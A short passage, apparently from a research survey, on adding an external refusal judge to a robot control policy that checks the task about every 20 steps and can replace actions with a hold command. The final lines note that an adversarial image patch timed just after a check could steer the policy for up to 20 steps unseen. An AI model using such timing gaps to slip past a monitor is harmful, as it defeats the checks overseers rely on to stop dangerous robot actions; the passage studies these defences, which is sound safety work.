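Chen and colleagues also describe adding refusal from outside the policy, using a separate judge that either lets the policy's action through or replaces it with a command to hold still, sometimes with the gripper open. The judge checks the task at the start and again about every 20 control steps. Its decision applies mainly before the robot commits to a dangerous movement, because stopping later can be physically unstable.

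If the judge is a VLM with safety training, CMRM or ShiftDC could help it recognise a harmful request despite the image. An attacker would then have to fool the judge as well as the policy. However, a patch that appears just after a check could affect the policy for up to 20 steps before the judge sees it.
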